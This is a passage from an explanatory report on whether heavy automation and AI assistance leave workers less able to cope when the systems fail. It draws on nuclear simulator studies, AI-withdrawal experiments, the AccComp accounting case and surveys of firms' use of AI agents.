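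In another Halden study, from 2009, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, videos and interviews for moments when the operators had lost track of what the plant was doing, and found 17 probable cases. After experts had examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But the study was exploratory and did not compare degrees of automation, so it can't show whether crews would have done better with less.

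Jamieson and Skraaning also cited three studies from outside the nuclear industry as evidence against the effect. Endsley pointed out that the results of all three were in the direction of the effect. In a study with six participants, those with more automation were slower when it was unreliable (p = .16). In another, with three participants in each condition, performance was worst in the most automated condition (p = .07). The third tested 20 air traffic controllers, who did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14). None of these results is statistically significant, so they don't confirm the effect, but they are poor evidence against it.

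### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement over the stuck valve grew into a wider debate about what researchers should call an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that some definitions are too narrow and others too broad. Researchers who count only faults inside the automation miss many real accidents, but if they count anything unexpected, two studies of "automation failure" may have little in common.

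They proposed three kinds of automation failure, alongside a category for human and organizational slips. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, lists the mechanisms in each, and all four have counterparts in an invoice office:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example in an invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation itself breaks, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power | The payment software crashes |
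| Systemic failure | Automation that works as intended gets bad data, clashes with another system or hides a fault elsewhere | A database supplies old bank details, and the software pays the wrong account |
| Interaction breakdown | The design misleads people or hides what the automation is doing | The software starts holding payments without showing this to the clerk |
| Human or organizational slip | People set up or use the automation wrongly, often because of poor training or policy | A clerk enters the wrong payment limit |

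Skraaning cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of the systemic kind. The automation worked as its designers intended, but it became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data.

Fifteen commentaries followed. Loft welcomed the classification but thought some categories overlapped. For instance, misleading advice could result from a programming error or from a design that confuses its users. Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this in their rejoinder and said they were running experiments to test whether systemic failures cause problems for operators.

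They also found wide agreement that experiments use too few kinds of failure. In a review of driving research, Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 automation failures and found only two studies with a systemic failure. The failures in the 2014 meta-analysis were complete breakdowns, which leaves a similar gap. Someone who copes well when software stops may cope badly when it keeps running on bad data, because that problem is less obvious.

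Endsley also defended the lumberjack effect, arguing that more automation makes trouble more likely rather than certain, so a few studies that don't find the effect can't refute it. Endsley cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judged that in 58 percent of them the crew had been out of the loop or had lost situation awareness.

The list shows that experienced professionals lose track of automation, sometimes with terrible results. It can't show that this happens more often with more automation, because it leaves out flights where crews coped and doesn't compare degrees of automation.

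Skraaning and Jamieson responded that the lumberjack effect is a general prediction about human performance, so its supporters should demonstrate it in realistic settings or narrow the claim. Endsley is right that a few null results don't refute a claim about probabilities. But someone still has to test the claim on professionals, and none of the simulator studies in this dispute clearly shows worse recovery with more automation.

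### Simulator studies from 2025 and 2026

Skraaning's group has started to test systemic failures directly, using a compact simulator of a small reactor at Halden. Each operator works alone and faces failures such as automation that hides a plant fault or two automatic systems that work against each other. The group wants to measure how such failures affect performance, then test ways to help operators. IFE (2024), the Norwegian institute that runs the laboratory, scheduled a talk on the second of these experiments for May 2025.

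Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, studied 20 professional air traffic controllers but later excluded three because of corrupted data. The controllers handled heavy simulated traffic in three eight-minute phases, first with extra automation, then with roughly their usual tools, and finally with the extra automation malfunctioning. In the last phase, the automation sometimes marked a conflict between aircraft as managed without resolving it.

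That is a realistic failure, but the researchers wanted to model the controllers' mental states, not test the lumberjack effect. No controller faced malfunctions with less automation, and all went through the phases in the same order. The performance score was also indirect. It was an expert's rating of the controller divided by the controller's self-rating, multiplied by the speed with which the controller answered a pop-up question. If two controllers performed equally well and answered equally fast, the one who gave the lower self-rating would score higher.

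### Experts, outside faults and lucky recoveries in firms

The skilled nuclear crews showed no clear loss when their automation stopped, which may reassure a firm whose staff are experts. But the procedure software seems to have been new to these operators, so their manual skills had no time to fade because of it. They were like clerks in the first weeks after an office installs payment software, who still remember how to pay invoices by hand. The experiment can't show how those clerks would do five years later. The operators also worked in crews of three, so one could notice what another had missed, a protection that a firm loses if it keeps only one clerk for emergencies.

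The debate over definitions matters for firms because many of their failures start outside the automation. Payment software depends on a bank, a supplier database and perhaps a cloud provider, and a fault in any of them can stop the work. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses the limits of the idea of automation failure as a system's boundaries widen. Managers can avoid the problem of definition by asking which work would stop, whatever the cause, and who could do it.

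It is also hard to tell how automated a real workplace is. In another Halden study, from 1998, experts sorted six realistic scenarios by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce this ranking from records of what the automatic systems had done, but they could get almost any ranking depending on the formula they used. They also describe airlines that defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and later abandoned them, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't form a single scale. A firm that tried to score its departments this way would probably have the same trouble.

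Firms also have less evidence about their own recoveries than a study of eight crews provides. An office may have had only one or two serious outages since it automated. Even if heavy automation made one recovery in three go badly, there would be a 44 percent chance that the office's first two recoveries both went well.

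## Studies of people whose AI help is withdrawn

A firm has few outages, but researchers can create one for hundreds of people at once by giving them AI help with a task and then taking it away. Many have recently done this with chatbots, using tasks such as arithmetic, reading, writing and programming, which are closer to office work than flying or running a reactor are.

People who do badly after the AI is gone may do so for three different reasons, and each takes a different kind of study to detect:

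| Reason | Example in an invoice office | What a study needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| They never learned the skill | A clerk hired after the software arrived has never matched an invoice by hand | Beginners who learn with or without AI, assigned at random, and then take a test without it |
| They lost a skill they had | A clerk with ten years' experience is out of practice | Skilled people tested before and after a long period with AI, alongside similar people who had none |
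| They are slow to switch back | A clerk who can still match invoices wastes the first morning of an outage | Sudden removal of the AI, then repeated tests to see whether the gap closes |

A drop in output after an AI is withdrawn does not by itself show that using it harmed people's performance. If a clerk pays 50 invoices a day with software and 30 without it, the difference may simply be the software's contribution. The software has harmed the clerk's unaided performance only if the clerk would now pay more than 30 a day had they never used it.

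### Learning with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place at a high school in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot that would give answers, a chatbot designed as a tutor that gave only hints, or no AI. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

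KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later test they took alone. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems and did as well on the test as students who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The students were still learning the material, so the lower scores mean they learned less than their classmates, not that they lost a skill.

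*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would write all the code if asked. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

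The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. But the programmers who had it scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of .74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17 percent, although 4.15 points is about 15 percent of the total.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. One likely reason is that the AI group had less practice with errors. During the tasks, the median programmer in that group ran into one error, compared with three in the group without AI.

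Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. However, the programmers chose these approaches themselves and the groups were small, so the difference could easily reflect prior differences between the people in them.

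This trial supports only half of the lumberjack effect, because the AI group knew less afterwards but had gained little while the assistant was working. It also suggests that experience protects people only partly, since the AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience. Even a veteran clerk may never learn to process a new kind of tax form if software handles it.

### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

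It is harder to show that professionals lose skills they already have, because the loss may take months or years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors carried out all 1,443 of the compared examinations without AI. The Decoder reports that there were 19 doctors, all of them experienced.

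The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decline, so the true change could be small or large.

These doctors already knew how to find adenomas, so a failure to learn can't explain the decline. But this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial. As Gan and Gan point out, it can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, differences between patients, or trends unrelated to AI. For example, if doctors began using the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have fewer. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which would remove only part of this problem.

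Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to a screen that marked growths, and so searched less actively without it. A doctor with this habit might recover after a few unaided examinations, but an average over three months wouldn't show that.

If the AI was responsible, the result would also complicate the advice from the 2014 meta-analysis, which attributed most of the danger to automation that chooses what to do. This tool only highlighted possible growths, and the doctor still decided what to do about them.

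Other evidence on colonoscopy is more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues studied a similar kind of AI, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes their study as a reassuring signal.

Gan and Gan propose a stronger design, in which an organization gives a new checking tool to its teams in random order. Researchers can then separate the tool's effects from general trends by comparing teams that have it with teams still waiting for it. They would test everyone's unaided work on comparable cases, and randomly assign some teams to extra training to see whether it makes up for the lost practice. A firm with many branches could do this with new invoice software, which it would probably install one branch at a time anyway.

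### The first minutes without AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to simulating an outage. In three randomized experiments, adults recruited online worked on fractions or reading comprehension problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 5 to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and participants had to do three more alone. The control group did the same problems without AI throughout.

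| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved (AI group / control group) | Final problems skipped (AI group / control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The AI had helped people solve more problems while they had it, but they did worse than the control group once it was gone.

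The gap in the first experiment is probably too large because the control group lost more of its weakest members to exclusion than the AI group did. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, whose weaker members could get answers from the assistant. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

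The AI group may have done worse because people were slow to switch back to working alone, or because they had missed practice. The control group worked through every problem itself, while people in the AI group could let the assistant do it. Three problems given right after the AI was removed are too few to tell which explanation is right. If the AI group had caught up over the next dozen problems, slow switching would be more likely. Liu and colleagues also don't know whether the gap would have lasted even a few hours.

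Some of the gap may come from unwillingness rather than inability. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. A clerk with angry suppliers on the phone has stronger reasons to keep going, but might still leave the difficult invoices until the software is back.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. These people solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people who cared less about the task may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to give up later. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of 97 people playing the board game Othello, describes an extreme case in which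 one player asked the assistant where to move and then just typed "now?" four times. This player did well with the AI and poorly without it.

### Experiments that found no loss

AI help does not always leave people worse off. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss. They had to use several sources of information to identify what was wrong in a business and propose a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated.

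Immediately afterwards, everyone answered more questions without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

However, these questions were about the business problem participants had just worked on, such as its root cause. The results suggest that people with AI understood that problem at least as well as people without it, but they don't show whether those people could have solved a new one alone. A clerk in an invoice office who can explain why the software held yesterday's payment might still struggle to decide whether to hold today's.

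The results may differ from those of Liu and colleagues because a chatbot's analysis of a business problem contains information that the reader can remember and use later, while the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next. Effort also seemed to matter, since among heavy users of the assistant, only those who had put sustained effort into the task did substantially better on the later questions.

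In some studies, the benefit of AI help ends when the help is withdrawn. Shen and Tamkin cite research on everyday writing tasks, such as drafting emails and performance reviews, in which AI improved people's work but did not improve what they later did alone. A firm in this position would lose the AI's contribution during an outage, but its staff would be no less capable than before the firm adopted AI.

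### When researchers vary how much the AI does

Most of these studies compare AI with no AI, so they can't show whether more automation is worse than less. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) draws on the 2014 meta-analysis to examine how AI tools for checking information affect their users over time, but few experiments have varied the amount of help.

The Turkish trial compared two chatbots, one that gave answers and one that tutored. The first did more of the students' work, and its users did worse on the later test than students with the tutor, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But they also solved fewer practice problems, which the effect does not predict. There was therefore no trade-off between performance during practice and performance afterwards.

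Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, varied the amount of help more directly. They gave 132 adults logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, then worked alone again. One group had no AI during those 20 minutes. The other two could ask for help once per puzzle, and the AI revealed the correct position of one object to one group and of three objects to the other.

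While the AI was available, people who could see three positions placed more objects correctly per minute than people without AI. Afterwards the two groups did about equally well. People who could see only one position did no better than the group without AI while they had the AI, and somewhat worse afterwards (p = .08). If the lumberjack effect applied here, the group that got the most help should have done worst afterwards, and it did not. But the one-position group's later difference from the no-AI group is not statistically significant, and comparing each AI group with the no-AI group doesn't show that the two AI groups differed from each other.

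The averages may also hide harm to weaker participants. Among people who had started out slow or inaccurate, those who could see three positions went on to place 2.63 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.36 for those who had worked without AI. Among stronger participants, those who could see three positions did better, at 5.19 compared with 4.82.

A second experiment from the same research group, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), instead varied how many points participants lost when they asked for help. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved, and lost 0.1 points per request for help in one group and 0.18 in another. Those who lost 0.1 points per request made 6.67 requests on average, twice as many as those who lost 0.18, though with 124 participants the size of this difference is uncertain.

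Once the AI was gone, all the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 87 in the expensive-help group and 92 in the group without AI. This resembles the delay that Griffiths and colleagues found in simulated air traffic control. Because the researchers set the price at random, the comparison is more trustworthy than one between people who chose to use a lot of AI and people who chose to use little.

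In the same experiment, people did worse without AI than their performance with it suggested. A manager who judges fallback capacity by the office's current output is likely to overestimate it in the same way.

The longest of these trials lasted 12 weeks. Researchers randomly assigned more than 200 chess students to one of two versions of an AI tutor, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Both gave tips at key moments, but one also gave extra help whenever the student asked. Students who could ask for help improved by 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for the others, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning?* The students who could ask for help also played 24 percent fewer training games (Glessmer, 2026), so they may have improved less partly because they practised less. Having help on demand reduced improvement much less among more motivated students.

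Another chess experiment, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI nudge you or tell you what to do?*, varied the stage of automation. About 300 players were sometimes told the best move, sometimes told only that the position was critical, and sometimes given no help. The researchers also examined the next moves, which players made on their own. The design can therefore be used to study how quickly people switch back to working unaided, and to test whether AI that chooses an action is riskier than AI that only directs attention.

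### Bans, outages and four days without a chatbot

In spring 2023, ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator intervened. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It found that Italian users became less likely to release software for the first two business days, then recovered. The brief drop seems to reflect the time users needed to adjust, though the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that some users may have got around the ban and others may never have used ChatGPT.

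Studies of the ban found opposite effects on beginners. In *Beyond Code* (2025), the productivity of novice programmers fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced programmers showed no significant change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. It also found little change among experienced programmers, apart from small declines in routine tasks such as debugging.

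Neither result is good evidence about whether programmers lost skills, because the ban came only about four months after ChatGPT's launch. A fall in output could also come from losing a useful tool rather than from any decline in their skills.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-day diary study in which ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea, most of them students, were asked to work without chatbots. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. They put some off, abandoned others and accepted lower standards, for example by sending emails in imperfect English. Some were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they worried about being a burden. Participants also reported understanding their work better when they did it themselves.

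The diaries can't show how much worse the work was, and they may understate the disruption. One participant said they would not have joined if they had had a coding assignment due that week. People can also put work off more easily when they know the AI will be back in four days. In a real outage, clerks who wait for the software to return may lose the time they needed to catch up.

Real outages of AI assistants avoid this problem, since nobody can plan around them. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* used Reddit posts to study how people reacted to a global ChatGPT outage in December 2024, but posts don't measure performance. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* used 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 to study retail investors. It compared trading during each outage with trading in the same stocks at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

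A firm could apply He's method to its own staff by logging when its AI assistant is down. It could compare the work staff complete during outages with what they completed in the same hours on earlier days, and check whether the shortfall grows the longer they have used the assistant. It would have to allow for improvements in the assistant, because losing a better tool reduces output more even if nobody has become less skilled. These comparisons could help fill a gap identified in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which argues that records of AI use at work cover far more people than experiments do, but show much less about which skills people are developing.

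## Field studies and surveys of firms

Experiments that take AI help away from people last for hours or weeks, and few of their participants are accountable to a client or a tax office. Field studies can follow employees for years and show how skills, staffing and knowledge of the software change together inside a firm. But they rarely have a comparison group, and usually nobody tested the employees' skills beforehand. Surveys cover far more firms but depend on what managers know and choose to report.

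Few firms would invite researchers to study the skills their staff have lost, and the most detailed case was found by accident. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, 2023) were interviewing accountants about automation in general when three of them mentioned struggling with a task their old software used to do.

### Seven years of automated accounting

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. One of its units keeps accounts for other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets. This includes fixed-asset accounting, which means recording the buildings, machines and vehicles a client owns and spreading their cost over several years.

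The job is hard because a client's accounts and its tax returns may spread an asset's cost over the years differently. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The client writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules allow a deduction of 25 percent of the remaining value each year. In the first year the tax deduction is €25,000, which is €15,000 more than the write-off in the accounts. In the second it is €18,750, or €8,750 more, which brings the total gap to €23,750. Someone has to record this gap every year for every asset. If nobody does, the books stop matching, and the mistake gets harder to trace over time.

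Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought specialized software. Accountants entered each asset's price and chose a method for writing it off, and the software did the calculations and produced the reports, including one laid out like the official tax form. When the law changed, the vendor updated the software.

Routine performance improved. The accountants had more time for other work, and the tax office, which had often written to ask about errors, rarely needed to any more. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all." (All the names are pseudonyms.)

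The firm's managers did take some precautions. They made one accountant the "key user," who attended outside training and taught the others. The software itself could show how it had processed each asset. The accountants made little use of any of this:

| Part of the job | Help available | What the accountants did |
|---|---|---|
| Following the calculations | A function that displayed the software's logic | Rarely opened it |
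| Keeping up with tax law | Vendor training, and sessions led by the key user | Outside training was optional, and one accountant often tuned out of the internal sessions |
| Checking the reports | Background information and draft answers to likely questions from the tax office | Sent the reports without further checks, and one accountant pasted in the draft answers |

The accountants remained legally responsible for these reports throughout.

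### Errors after the software was gone

In 2015, AccComp's senior managers decided to run all accounting on one central system and drop the specialized software, without realizing how much of the work it had been doing. The central system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

A few months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax write-offs. The old software had always done this automatically, and Amy, one of the accountants, said they had not known they were supposed to do it. AccComp had to bring in the software vendor's consultants, who traced the missing entries and produced correct tax reports. According to one accountant, the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. At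 least one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

AccComp had lost fallback capacity in all three ways a firm can lose it. Accountants who once did the work were out of practice, the person who knew most about it had left, and nobody who remained knew everything the software did. The last of these caused the errors in the balance sheets, because accountants who are out of practice can look up how to make an entry only if they know that the entry exists.

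The case also shows why counting the remaining staff can be misleading. AccComp still employed accountants with years of experience, and a manager could easily have assumed that they could do the work without the automated system.

### How the skill loss stayed hidden

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a feedback model based on the work of the management writer Peter Senge. It has four loops:

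- **Reliance:** The task is a burden, so accountants leave more of it to the software, which makes it less of a burden.
- **Mindfulness:** Accountants do the task attentively, become more skilled and find it easier. This takes longer to pay off.
- **Individual skill erosion:** Relying on the software makes accountants complacent, so they pay less attention and their skill declines. The task then becomes harder to do unaided, which makes them rely on the software even more.
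- **Organizational skill erosion:** Relying on the software improves the firm's results, so managers become complacent too and stop insisting on training. The accountants then pay still less attention.

Reliance and mindfulness both make the task less burdensome, but reliance does so immediately. The two erosion loops then make that reliance harder to reverse.

Neither the accountants nor their managers noticed that the accountants were losing a skill their work no longer required. The reports were correct, the tax office was asking fewer questions than before, and the firm did not test what its accountants knew about fixed assets. Even Carol, who ran the unit and knew the subject well, was surprised when an accountant was asked where a number came from and could only say that it came from the software's report.

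The function that explained the software's logic may even have made matters worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that accountants found it easier to stop thinking about the task because they believed they could look up an explanation whenever they needed one. Organizations that rely on an AI system's explanations to keep staff competent should check how often staff read them.

"Complacency" may not be the right word. The researchers use it to mean assuming that all is well. In a stricter sense, it means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants. The accountants may not have been complacent in that sense, because by their account the software worked faultlessly for seven years. More checking might have found almost no errors, but it would have kept the accountants familiar with the work. A manager who judges checks only by the errors they catch will miss that benefit.

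The model is a plausible account of the case, but the case can't test it because the researchers built the model from the same interviews. They also showed it to practising accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work, but that doesn't show it is true. The model also has no quantities, so it can't predict whether skills fade in six months or six years.

### Two years to recover

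The accountants first opened old client files, which they could still read in an offline version of the software, and exported spreadsheets to work out how the software had calculated its figures. This was enough for some of the simpler cases. They also studied the software's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help.

AccComp held workshops on example cases and sent accountants on outside courses, this time with compulsory attendance. Accountants wrote manuals so that the knowledge would not depend on one person again. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm dropped the software, their skills were clearly improving. The firm later tried to automate some repetitive steps in the new system, but expected the team to understand the work themselves.

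The two years at AccComp aren't comparable with the delays in the laboratory experiments, which were all much shorter. The students in the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues were slower at something they already knew how to do. AccComp's accountants had to relearn part of their job while doing the rest of it. Two years is also calendar time, and they spent only part of it retraining.

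The remedy depends on why staff lack the skills. Sue had deep experience of fixed assets before the software arrived. Amy and another accountant, Mary, joined at around the time the firm installed it, and they never learned the finer points as well as Sue had. So what the researchers call skill erosion includes skills that some staff never fully acquired. A refresher course might be enough for someone like Sue, but newer staff would need to learn parts of the job for the first time. As the years pass, more of a firm's staff will need this first-time training.

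### How much one firm can show

The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 worked at AccComp, two at the software's vendor and one at a national association of accounting firms. Only four had lost skills themselves. Their accounts agreed, but they were colleagues who had been through the same trouble and had probably discussed it.

All the interviews took place between November 2016 and September 2020, after the firm had dropped the software, so they depend on memory. The length of the automated period is also uncertain, because an earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), puts it at over a decade instead of seven years. Nobody measured the accountants' skills in 2008 or 2015, so it is impossible to tell how much skill they lost.

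The case can't show how common such losses are either. The researchers studied AccComp because it was in trouble, and a firm whose staff coped well after losing their software would have given them less to study. Other research on office software is mixed. The 2018 paper cites a study by Sayed in which companies' general planning software did not deskill employees, and one by Orellana in which employees knew less about the task but more about the system. Knowing the system well helps much less once the system is gone, unless, as at AccComp, people can use what remains of it to work out what it did.

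AccComp's managers chose to remove the software, which in some ways made recovery easier than it would be after a sudden failure. The accountants could still open old files, and the vendor was still in business and had consultants available. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, or a faulty update had hit all its clients at once, AccComp might have had neither the files nor the consultants.

In other ways the withdrawal was harder than an outage, because the software was never coming back. A firm that loses its software for three days needs staff who can handle the urgent cases and keep track of the rest, but they don't need to have mastered the whole subject.

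The AccComp case is consistent with the lumberjack effect but does not establish it. Routine performance improved with the software, and the accountants struggled without it, but there is no comparison group of similar accountants who used less automation over the same seven years. The case is stronger evidence about how the damage occurs. It shows that a firm can lose the ability to do the work even when it keeps its staff, offers them training, and buys software with built-in explanations.

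### How much autonomy firms give AI

AccComp's software followed fixed rules, but many firms are now adopting AI agents. The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which asked about agents.

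| What firms use agents for | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any use | 80% |
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Acting alone except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of 105 firms is about two. Even counting plans for the next year, no more than 9 percent expected to use agents for any one of the most sensitive jobs, such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Big investment firms seem equally cautious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026).

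Other surveys report much more autonomy. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58 percent of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2 percent in the UK survey. The surveys may have covered different kinds of firms, but much of the gap could come from what each one counts as autonomy. An agent that issues refunds of up to £50 without asking anyone has some autonomy, but it would not count as broadly autonomous in the UK survey.

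It is also hard to tell how quickly autonomy is growing. The Stack's *uk banks deploy fully autonomous ai models despite systemic risk* describes a Bank of England survey in which 2 percent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and 55 percent involved some automated decision-making. The 2 percent in the 2026 survey is a share of firms, not uses, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A bank with fifty AI systems, one of them a fully autonomous agent, would have an autonomy rate of 2 percent by the first measure and count as one whole firm by the second.

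The low figure for broad autonomy offers only limited reassurance that firms could still do the work themselves if their systems failed. People can lose their grasp of a task well before a machine does it without them, if their own part shrinks to entering data and passing on results. AccComp's software would not have counted as broadly autonomous, because it acted within set rules and an accountant entered the data and sent off the reports. The closest match among the survey's categories is the one that 46 percent of firms reported.

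The survey's questions about agents also leave out older kinds of automation. A bank that has used conventional software to calculate interest for twenty years may have nobody who could do it by hand, whether or not it uses AI agents.

### What firms would have left without AI

None of these figures measures fallback capacity. A bank can report how many agents it uses without knowing whether its staff could manage without them. Similarly, AccComp's managers could have described their software accurately in 2014 and still misjudged how well their accountants could work without it.

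The closest evidence is about how well firms understand and supervise the AI systems they use. In the 2026 UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35 percent two years earlier. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood such outside systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网. DIGIT reports that 94 percent of firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

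AccComp's experience suggests that a firm can lose knowledge of the task itself when it relies on a supplier, even if leaving the technical details to that supplier may be sensible. AccComp's accountants stopped following tax law because the vendor followed it for them, and the firm then had to hire the vendor's consultants to find out what was missing from its books. That remedy works for one client at a time, but a fault at one of the three largest cloud and computing providers could leave many firms needing help on the same day, because those three accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported.

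Most firms have not replaced their staff with AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years.

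These figures date from early 2026, and AI systems have become much more capable since. The figures also measure only total jobs. A firm could move thirty of its forty invoice clerks to other work without changing its headcount, and after two years those thirty might be little better prepared for an outage than new recruits. Averages can also hide large cuts in a single function, such as customer service.

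Use within firms is uneven too. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* says that four in five financial firms use AI at some level, with a wide gap between early experiments and use across the whole institution. While a firm is still experimenting, the old way of working probably still exists alongside the new one. This is the easiest time to record how long the work takes by hand and who can do it, because a year or two later the firm may have to reconstruct both from memory.

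A firm that replaces staff with AI may later hire people back for at least two reasons. The AI may have done the daily work badly, for example by giving customers poor answers, in which case routine performance never improved and there was no trade-off. Or the AI may have worked well until it failed, and the firm then found that it could not cope. Only the second reason would support the lumberjack effect. To tell them apart, one would need to know how good the service was before the change, while the AI was working and after it stopped.

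Researchers can still learn about recovery from rehiring. A firm could record how many former employees came back, how long it took to fill the other posts, and how many weeks new staff needed to reach the old speed. The last two, added together, give a rough estimate of how long the firm would be short of people if it had to stop using the AI for good.

A survey could measure fallback capacity more directly by asking managers when staff last ran the function without the software, and for how long. It could also ask how many current employees have done this and what share of a normal day's work they could complete. Many managers probably wouldn't know, which would also be informative. UK banks may be better prepared than most firms because their regulators require them to plan for disruption.

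### Scientists who check AI agents

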